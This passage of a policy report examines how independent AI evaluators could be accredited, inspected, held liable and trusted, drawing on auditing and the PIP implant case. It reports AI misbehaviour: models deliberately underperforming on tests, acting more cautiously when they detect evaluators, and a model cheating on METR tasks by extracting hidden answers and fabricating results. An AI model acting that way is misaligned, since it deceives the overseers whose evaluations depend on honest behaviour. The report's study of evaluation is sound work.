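| Exceptions to access grow with each new contract | The access terms in each report | New products have brought in more customer data |
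| Evaluators can speak only to employees the company has approved | Published terms and interviews with staff | A short pilot with a narrow question |
| Reports appear late, and only when the findings are bad | Announced and actual publication dates | Serious findings take longer to check |
| The body learns of a conflict from journalists | Corrections and late disclosures | An employee did not know about a relative's shares |

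## Qualifying, inspecting and holding liable the evaluators

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest can still do bad work. It might score a biology test with a faulty answer key, or declare a model safe after asking it only easy questions. Most readers of its report could not spot these mistakes, so somebody else has to check that the evaluator is competent.

### Standards and accreditation

Two international organisations, ISO and the IEC, jointly publish standards for bodies that test, inspect or certify things.

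ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have competent staff and suitable equipment, keep records that would let somebody repeat the test, and estimate the uncertainty of their results. A laboratory that develops its own method must show that the method suits its purpose. An AI evaluator working to this standard would record the exact model version, prompts, software and scoring rules. It would also run each test several times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

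ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies, whose staff examine something and use professional judgement to decide whether it meets a requirement, as lift inspectors do. An embedded evaluator does similar work when checking whether a developer's monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to firms that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to manage AI. This work most closely resembles the audits Illinois will require, which check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Certification does not show whether a particular model is safe.

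Any evaluator can claim to follow a standard, but to become accredited it has to let assessors from a separate body read its records, watch its staff work and return regularly. Accreditation can also help an evaluator abroad, because accreditors in many countries have agreed, without a treaty, to recognise one another's decisions.

Kalkar and colleagues write that the criteria and institutions for accrediting AI evaluators do not exist yet. That is true for organisations that test frontier models, but the American accreditor ANAB already accredits firms that certify AI management systems. NIST, which houses CAISI, also runs a laboratory accreditation programme that could add AI testing.

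### Designation for defined kinds of work

Accreditation shows that an evaluator works competently, while designation lets it do a particular job under a public scheme. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each designation to defined categories of work, so that an organisation qualified to evaluate AI tutors could not assess hacking capabilities. If no single evaluator had all the skills for a job, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. A small evaluator could meet the quality requirements with detailed protocols and conflict declarations instead of a compliance department. Individual evaluators would hold professional certificates that they had to renew, and their employer's designation would depend on those certificates staying valid.

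The designation and oversight body that runs this scheme could be a government agency or a private organisation. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, an American non-profit that accredits engineering degrees using expert reviewers, published criteria, regular reassessment and an appeals procedure. They think independence from government might protect the body from political changes and public-sector salary caps. CAISI's troubles in 2026 support their point about political changes. However, a private body with the power to put an evaluator out of business would need to be supervised by a public agency to satisfy the American courts.

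Their separation of functions keeps this body from evaluating models itself, because it might then have to judge a report that contradicts its own. Suppose it found a model safe, and a month later a designated evaluator reported that the same model helps with cyberattacks. If the developer complained that the evaluator's work was poor and the body rejected the report, nobody could tell whether the report was bad or the body was protecting its own finding.

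However, the body's inspectors may lose the ability to judge tests if they never test models themselves. They could keep their skills by rerunning parts of finished evaluations, provided they used the results only to judge the evaluator.

### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, an outside provider gives several laboratories the same sample, whose correct result it already knows, and compares their answers. Forensic laboratories take these tests regularly, and ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the providers. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take them too, with some tests hidden in routine work, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center in Texas already disguises test samples as ordinary cases.

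Models with deliberately hidden faults, which a fund administrator could use to check evaluators' accuracy, could also be used to test whether evaluators are qualified. For example, a model might be trained to underperform on biology questions that look like a test. In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data, so the exercise measured access as well as skill.

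A fair proficiency test would therefore give evaluators the same access they have in their real work. It should also include some models without a planted fault, to identify evaluators who report faults in every model. A pass would still show only that a team can find the kinds of fault the provider thought to plant.

### How the PCAOB inspects audits

Financial auditing has the most developed system for checking finished work. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they are American and have more than 100 listed clients, and inspects smaller American firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors read parts of selected audits, usually the most complex or risky ones. The most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed.

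In 2025, inspectors reviewed parts of 780 audits and visited 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). The table shows the share of reviewed audits with a Part I.A deficiency.

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The four largest US firms (the "Big Four") | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
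| US firms outside the global networks, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The overall rate had been 46 per cent in 2023, according to the PCAOB. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that a separate programme for audits of brokerage firms found faults in 66 per cent of those it selected in 2025.

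#### What a deficiency rate measures

An auditor can fail to check a figure that turns out to be right, so a rate of 23 per cent does not mean that 23 per cent of companies published false accounts. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the figure was right, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's own books.

The rate also does not describe all audits, because inspectors favour risky ones. Of the 64 Deloitte audits reviewed in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), inspectors chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team studying particular topics. Three were deficient, all among the 48 chosen for risk, and none led to corrected accounts or a withdrawn opinion. The PCAOB warns that its mix of audits changes, so results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

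The rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. At Ernst & Young, deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to 3 of 64 in a year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's overall improvement at 1 in 14,000. It offers the speculative explanation that the regulator may have become laxer, since the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge draft findings privately, first before the board and then before the SEC.

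The other evidence is mixed. Favouritism towards the Big Four would not explain why the rate fell even further at the other American firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, though general leniency might. The Big Four's rate was also only 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. But Canada's regulator found significant problems in 23 per cent of the files it inspected in 2025, barely below 24 per cent the year before (CPAB (2026)), and an international survey of regulators found a slight increase, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. These regulators inspect different audits, so their results cannot settle the question.

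An AI oversight body could make its own rate easier to interpret by reporting randomly chosen cases separately. It should also publish how many draft findings it dropped after an evaluator objected.

### How many evaluations to inspect

Suppose an evaluator completes 20 evaluations in a year, 3 of them defective, and the oversight body inspects 5 at random. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 evaluations from 20, and 6,188 of them include none of the defective ones. The inspectors therefore have a 40 per cent chance of missing all three.

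| Evaluations inspected | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of catching all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 1% |
| 8 | 81% | 5% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 12 | 95% | 19% |
| 15 | 99% | 40% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Five inspections may be enough to discourage carelessness, especially if they happen every year. An evaluator that produced three defective evaluations out of 20 each year would have an 84 per cent chance of getting caught at least once in two years. But five inspections are unlikely to find every bad report. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every defect they see. If they noticed only 70 per cent of them, the chance of catching at least one defective evaluation with five inspections would fall from 60 to 45 per cent.

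Inspectors can improve their chances of catching a defective evaluation by looking where mistakes are likely. If they correctly judged that all three defective evaluations were among the ten with the tightest deadlines, and picked five of those ten at random, they would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. But on average 30 per cent of the evaluations they inspected would be defective, twice the true rate of 15 per cent. The PCAOB's rates probably overstate the share of deficient audits for the same reason.

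Kalkar and colleagues would combine random checks with inspections of high-consequence evaluations and of cases that attract credible complaints. Because only a few companies build frontier models, the body could probably inspect every evaluation that clears a model of a catastrophic risk, and a random sample of the rest.

### Suspension and withdrawal

Under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose, the body would inspect each evaluation and either accept it, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator would get a deadline for fixing minor problems. If its conclusions lacked support, it would have to repeat its analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the body would stop giving the evaluator new work and review its designation.

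The PCAOB can also penalize a firm without suspending it, by publishing criticisms of the firm's quality control. It keeps these criticisms private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems. On 1 September 2026 it published previously withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason (PCAOB (2026)). The threat of publicity gives firms a reason to improve, but clients may rely on a badly run firm during that year. A year would be too long for AI evaluators, since leading developers release a new model about every two months.

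Withdrawing an evaluator's authorisation is hard when there are few evaluators. After prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen over Enron in 2002, the firm stopped auditing public companies, leaving four large accounting firms instead of five. Regulators have since had reason to worry about losing another. If only three organisations could evaluate biological risks, an oversight body would have the same reason to hesitate before removing one.

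Designating evaluators by category lets the body suspend an evaluator's biology work while its cybersecurity team continues. If a method proves faulty, the body should also reopen earlier evaluations that used it and warn anyone still relying on them.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for about 300,000 women around the world. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. EU law required PIP to have a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private certifier that a member state has designated. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, in 1997.

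TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's design documents and its quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants had ruptured. PIP went out of business, and many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it too.

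Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 and argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all steps needed to meet its obligations. The court also found that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensating patients to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim four months later.

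French courts disagreed on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the reversal in 2018 and sent the case to an appeals court in Paris. That court found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent, 11 years after the fraud was discovered.

An AI evaluator that only reads a developer's procedures and tests the model it is given could miss a similar substitution. It should also test the version that customers use, without warning the developer, and compare the developer's account of its training with the computing logs. The law should list these checks, so that courts do not have to decide years later whether a careful evaluator would have made them. In 2017 the EU made unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers compulsory at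 least once every five years.

### Liability for a careless evaluation

Under ordinary negligence law, an evaluator is liable if it owed someone a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable evaluator would have, and so caused harm. The duty of care can be hard to establish. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on their report, because the same duty could have extended to an unlimited number of strangers. Courts may treat physical injury differently. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

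A legislature can keep liability for negligence but cap the amount. Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor for simple negligence at €16 million. The Great American AI Act draft would go much further and give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

Suppose an evaluator with $5 million in assets and $20 million in insurance clears a model that then causes $1 billion in damage, and the developer goes bankrupt. The table shows roughly how much the victims could collect from the evaluator if they sued and won.

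| Rule | Careless mistake | Deliberate falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $25 million, and the evaluator closes | $5 million, because insurance normally excludes deliberate wrongdoing |
| Negligence with a $20 million cap | $20 million from the insurer | $5 million, because caps normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing |
| Immunity except for wilful misconduct | Nothing | $5 million |

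Under every rule, the victims would recover at most 2.5 per cent of their losses from the evaluator, so liability does more to encourage careful work than to compensate people after a catastrophe.

Supporters of immunity can point out that small non-profits would not risk bankruptcy for a modest fee, and that insurers may refuse to cover them. A developer could also threaten to sue an evaluator to get a report softened. The American government has broad protection when its inspectors make mistakes. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court blocked claims that the FAA had been negligent in certifying aircraft after only spot checks. An IVO doing similar work for the public could reasonably ask for the same protection.

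But an FAA inspector doesn't compete for customers. An immune IVO whose clients choose it could win business by being quick and cheap, and would owe no damages if it missed a danger. Immunity would also remove insurers' reason to check its methods. If the draft's rule had applied in the PIP case, the women would have had to prove that TÜV Rheinland knowingly did wrong, and the French finding of negligence would not have been enough.

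The case for giving evaluators immunity is much stronger when they warn about a model than when they call it safe. A law could protect them from developers' lawsuits over any warning they gave in good faith. If they negligently called an unsafe model safe, they would still be liable, up to the amount of their compulsory insurance. A false alarm could still cost a developer a lot of money, so developers would need a quick way to appeal to the regulator. Evaluators might also become reluctant to call any model safe, which is tolerable while their methods are weak.

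### Licensing before the methods are ready

Critics of compulsory evaluation have long argued that the field is too immature for it. *Required Evaluations* (2024), by the NTIA, part of the US Commerce Department, cites this objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards and the burden on small businesses, but thought requirements, where warranted, would expose false claims and encourage better evaluation.

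The objection still has force because AI auditors have few agreed standards and their tests can mislead them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the asker appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Even an evaluator that keeps perfect records might therefore learn only how a model behaves with evaluators.

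A licence could make weak evidence of this kind look stronger than it is. American courts accepted bite-mark comparisons for decades before a presidential science council concluded in 2016 that the method was far from scientifically valid. Licensing the examiners would have made juries trust them more without making their comparisons more accurate.

Kalkar and colleagues reply that designation should develop in stages. At first the body would check evaluators' technical skills, subject knowledge and quality management, which it can already verify. Separate institutions would study which methods measure what evaluators say those methods measure, much as nuclear regulators compare computer predictions of a reactor's behaviour with experiments. Once a method had passed, evaluators would have to use it to keep their designation. Until then, they would have to disclose when no reliable method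 existed for a question.

The requirements would need frequent revision. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, cite AutoGPT, a 2023 program that turned text-only models into agents that could carry out multi-step plans. Nobody auditing those models for their existing uses had tested for that. The paper proposes a permanent board to keep audit standards current, because fixed ones go out of date within a year or so. Frequent changes would make results harder to compare over time, and developers would try to influence the board.

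A gradual start would also avoid the shortage of certifiers that the EU created when it tightened its rules after the PIP scandal. So few qualified in time that in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply.

The first stage risks becoming permanent, because evaluators who qualified on easy terms have a reason to oppose harder ones. Early designations should therefore be provisional, expire after about two years and limit what evaluators may certify. A provisional evaluator could confirm from a developer's records that the developer had run the tests it promised, but could not certify that a model would never work against its developer, because nobody has a validated test for that.

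## Publishing findings and earning acceptance

Developers, governments and the public may not accept an evaluation body's findings, even if it has skilled staff and secure funding. Legitimacy gives people a reason to accept a finding they dislike. It depends on who had a say in the body, whether its procedures are fair, and whether its findings prove right and useful. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

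An evaluation body can have broad membership, technical competence or official recognition without having all three. The UN's AI panel has members from around the world but cannot test a model. METR tests models in detail, but no public authority chose it. Before 2008 the credit rating agencies had official recognition, but their ratings of mortgage securities were badly wrong.

A new body has few past findings to check, so at first people will judge it mainly by its procedures. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents in the 1980s about their dealings with the police and courts. People who thought officials had treated them fairly were more willing to accept decisions, including ones that went against them. The effect is probably weaker for a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

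### Who receives which findings

Kalkar and colleagues propose sending different readers different parts of a report. Suppose a hospital uses an assistant built on a leading model. Evaluators find that one prompt gets past the model's biology safeguards and that the assistant misreads some drug doses.

| Reader | What the reader receives | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and designation body | The full report on the developer's system | The exact prompt and the transcripts |
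| Regulator or court | The full report, if a company has to correct something | The same, under the same security rules |
| Arbitrator or appeal panel | The parts relevant to a dispute | The dose tests, if the hospital contests them |
| Hospital | Findings about its own use of the model | Which doses the assistant misreads, but no trade secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous results from many evaluations | How often similar safeguards fail |
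| Public | A formal statement, plus the anonymous results | The version tested, the overall result and its limits |

A weakness of this scheme is that if a careless evaluator clears a dangerous model, the company doesn't have to correct anything, so the regulator never sees the report it most needs to question. Regulators should therefore be able to request any full report. The designation body should also compare each public statement with the full report, because a company will prefer a bland summary. In the hospital case, the statement could disclose that evaluators got past the safeguards, but not how they did it.

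Kalkar and colleagues also want the full report to link each conclusion to its evidence and to separate the planned tests from any that evaluators added along the way. An evaluator who runs 50 extra tests will probably find something odd by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), accepts that companies, governments and outside researchers will disclose different amounts, but argues that common principles would make their results easier to compare.

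### Replies, redactions and appeals

When evaluators find a serious fault, they should state what evidence would show that the company has fixed it. The company can then correct the fault or give reasons for disputing the finding. After a correction, Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluators retest the system and check that the fix has not caused new problems. For example, a filter added to block a dangerous prompt might also block a nurse's ordinary question about infection.

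A company's reply to the findings needs a deadline. British public inquiries let people respond to criticism before publication, and in the Iraq War inquiry this stage took months. Ten working days should be enough for most AI evaluations. If the danger is urgent, the body can publish first and add the company's reply later.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, but a record of what the evaluator removed lets readers judge what they are missing. Lucas Sato of METR posted a partial record of this kind on LessWrong for an earlier METR report on an OpenAI model. The removed material included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, but readers had to take that claim on trust.

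A fuller log would record why each detail was removed, who requested the removal and when it will be reconsidered. Details of a fault may be safe to publish once the developer has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

If a company still disputes a finding, Kalkar and colleagues propose referring it to a panel of designated evaluators who took no part in the original work. The fund administrator would choose the panel and pay it from the protected reserve, so neither side could select the reviewers. Any unresolved disagreement would stay visible in the record.

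The proposal describes appeals only by companies, which will contest an unfair warning but not an undeserved pass. The body should also accept appeals from customers, employees and other evaluators who have new evidence. The field is so small that panel members will often know the original evaluators or compete with them, so at least one member should come from another field, such as statistics.

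Evaluators should give a reason for any finding of "insufficient evidence", because the remedy depends on the reason. If the developer withheld records, a regulator can demand them. If the evaluators ran out of time, they can resume testing. If no reliable test exists, more access will not help, and nobody should certify the model on that point. Evaluators could also use this finding to avoid offending a client, so inspectors should look closely at anyone who reports it unusually often.

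### Reading METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, METR published a short evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI had given METR online access to the final model and to a version without safeguards, and had let it see the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and written answers to questions about its practices. METR could therefore study the model's behaviour closely, but its list of what it received does not include the weights, the training data or a search of OpenAI's internal logs.

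METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating.

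| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discarded those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. If it had published only the first, which follows the standard method, readers would not have known that another reasonable choice gave a figure six times as high. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

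METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depends partly on the developer's own figures.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported fairly obvious cheating and concealment by the model, which suggested that it would notice worse behaviour too. But catching clumsy deception is weak evidence that a developer would catch skilful deception. METR itself wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to hide them. The following month OpenAI's agents, some of them running on Sol, attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop them.

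METR discloses in a note at the top that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says in a footnote that both sides informally understood this approval as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

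The companies in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication. However, each could silently leave before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and then withdrew.

METR has been more open about changes to its own text. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences.

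Readers can also check which of a body's evaluations involved developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

### Public trust in independent evaluators

Much of the survey evidence comes from Fathom, which campaigns for laws on IVOs. Fathom's *AI Governance* (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans trusted independent experts on governing AI, compared with 61 per cent for technology companies, 51 per cent for federal agencies and 37 per cent for elected officials.

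Experts also came first in Fathom's two earlier surveys. Fathom (2024) worked with one Democratic and one Republican pollster to survey 1,515 registered voters online in July 2024, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The 2025 survey, *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action*, used more than 2,036 interviews, as well as focus groups in California and Ohio.

Fathom takes no money from AI developers or other corporations, but it does promote a policy. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* calls IVOs a key part of its governance work. Kalkar and colleagues cite Fathom's finding that 67 per cent of Americans have a positive impression of IVOs. Few respondents can have known the term beforehand, so their answers probably depended on how Fathom described it. "Independent experts" is also a flattering label. People might feel differently about a named evaluator once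 they learned who funds it and where its staff used to work.

Support also depends on whether a question mentions trade-offs. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University finding that 86 per cent of Americans favour compulsory "independent safety standards" even if AI development slows down. But Fathom found that people were split between requiring child-safety checks before launch and allowing faster release with monitoring. Support for international coordination on human-level AI fell sharply when the question made clear that the United States would give up some control. These questions cover different policies, so the results do not contradict each other, but broad approval of independent standards may not last if they delay a popular product.

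Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, found that people had little trust in AI and were more concerned than excited about it. They therefore have a reason to want evaluators, but the poll does not show that they would believe them. A more useful survey would describe a real evaluation and tell half the respondents that the developer had paid for it.

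### African evaluators and control over tests

A national survey of Americans cannot show whether people elsewhere accept American or British evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who controls the tests, using a framework called PAAI, short for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes control over what to test and how to score it (design authority) and control over the necessary computing power, data, money and models (infrastructure authority). Access covers the terms on which evaluators can use these resources. An adequate test is rigorous and suits local conditions. Independent evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

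Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa between 2022 and 2025. In some, outsiders controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients for a study of medical AI, but researchers in Spain designed the tests and analysed the results. The work needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware was not the obstacle to doing it in Africa.

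Other projects had African designers but depended on outside resources. The Masakhane research community translated two English tests into six African languages for the Uhura benchmark, then tested OpenAI and Anthropic models using free credits that OpenAI provided and could withdraw.

Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. A South African team tested how well models recognised sentiment in tweets, using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

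Kenya's AI Safety Institute similarly lacked control in a joint test by the international network of government institutes in July 2025. Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them and led the scoring. Automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the scoring model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the scorers. Canada is richer but also has no record of running models in the network's tests, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. Either country may have chosen its role.

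All 12 African projects relied on temporary resources. One benchmark, IrokoBench, combined five short-term sources. Such funding can pay for a good evaluation, but the team may have no money or computing power when the next model appears. Adan and colleagues therefore call for multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and authority over priorities. In joint tests, they would let each institute run models directly, publish separately, and lead at least one type of task, including its scoring.

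The 12 projects are not a representative sample, and public documents may leave out some of the participants' work. Adan and colleagues also include the ability to run tests in their definition of independence, so the link between independence and control over infrastructure is partly true by definition. Their argument about funding, that no evaluator could monitor successive models on credits that may expire between releases, is stronger because it doesn't depend on the framework.

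They also point out that organisations with good infrastructure wrote most of the minimum standards for independent evaluation, including AEF-1. None of the eight projects with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's conditions. A law that made the standard compulsory could shut out such evaluators unless it also provided funding for what they lack.

### Secrecy, openness and speed

The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can take back a dangerous publication. Apollo Research (2023) gave this reason for "differential publishing", in which it decides project by project whether to share findings with a few colleagues or with everyone, and is cautious in unclear cases. If a method for bypassing a biology safeguard leaked, it could help cause the harm that evaluators are trying to prevent, and developers might then refuse access to every evaluator.

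Supporters of openness reply that the people who bear the risk cannot check a secret finding. Secrecy can hide an evaluator's mistakes or spare a company embarrassment as easily as it protects security. Kalkar and colleagues find no tested consensus on how much protection companies' information needs. They also consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague.

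Evaluators can avoid much of this conflict by reporting that a danger exists without explaining how to produce it. Sometimes attackers will look for a hole in a safeguard just because they have heard there is one. It is then reasonable to delay publication briefly for a fix, provided that the regulator knows and the delay has an end date.

Broad representation can slow evaluation. A committee that represented every affected region and profession might not finish discussing its test plan before the next model was released, and a dangerous model could harm the people the committee wanted to include. This is a strong argument for a small expert team.

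But a small team can quickly reach confident, wrong conclusions about people it did not consult, as the trouble with Kiswahili scoring suggests. Changing a test once countries are using it is also harder than designing it well. Governments that had no say may ignore the results or set up rival bodies.

An evaluation body can get much of the benefit of both a broad council and a small testing team by giving them different jobs. The council could set priorities and review the scoring methods once a year, while the team tests each model without waiting for the council's approval.

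### Signs that acceptance is failing

Developers may ignore findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, and that companies have no obligation to listen to government testers. An evaluation body can reveal when developers ignore its findings by publishing, a year after each report, which recommendations the developer followed and why it rejected the rest.

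Companies can also comply with a law without taking evaluation seriously. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology suggests the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. Employers had considerable freedom to decide that the law did not cover their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it.

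Rival evaluations are healthy when they expose mistakes, but a bad sign when each side cites only the evaluator it likes. Suppose an evaluation body warns about a model, and a consultancy hired by the developer then calls the model safe. If the consultancy tested a later version, both may be right. If they used the same version and evidence, they should publish a joint note explaining the assumption they disagree on. A refusal to write one would suggest that at least one of them cares more about defending its client or its reputation than about resolving the disagreement.

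A developer's refusal to take part can look like a scheduling problem or an expired contract. An evaluation body can make refusals easier to recognize by publishing a list of every developer it approached and how each responded, including any later withdrawal. If a developer turns away every evaluator, the developer is probably the problem. If several developers reject one body but accept others, that body may have unfair procedures, or the others may be more lenient.

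The people whose help evaluators need can also refuse to give it. If Kenya's institute decided to stop translating and checking tests that others control, the network would lose its best source of Kiswahili expertise, and its automated scorers might keep producing results that nobody involved could recognise as wrong.
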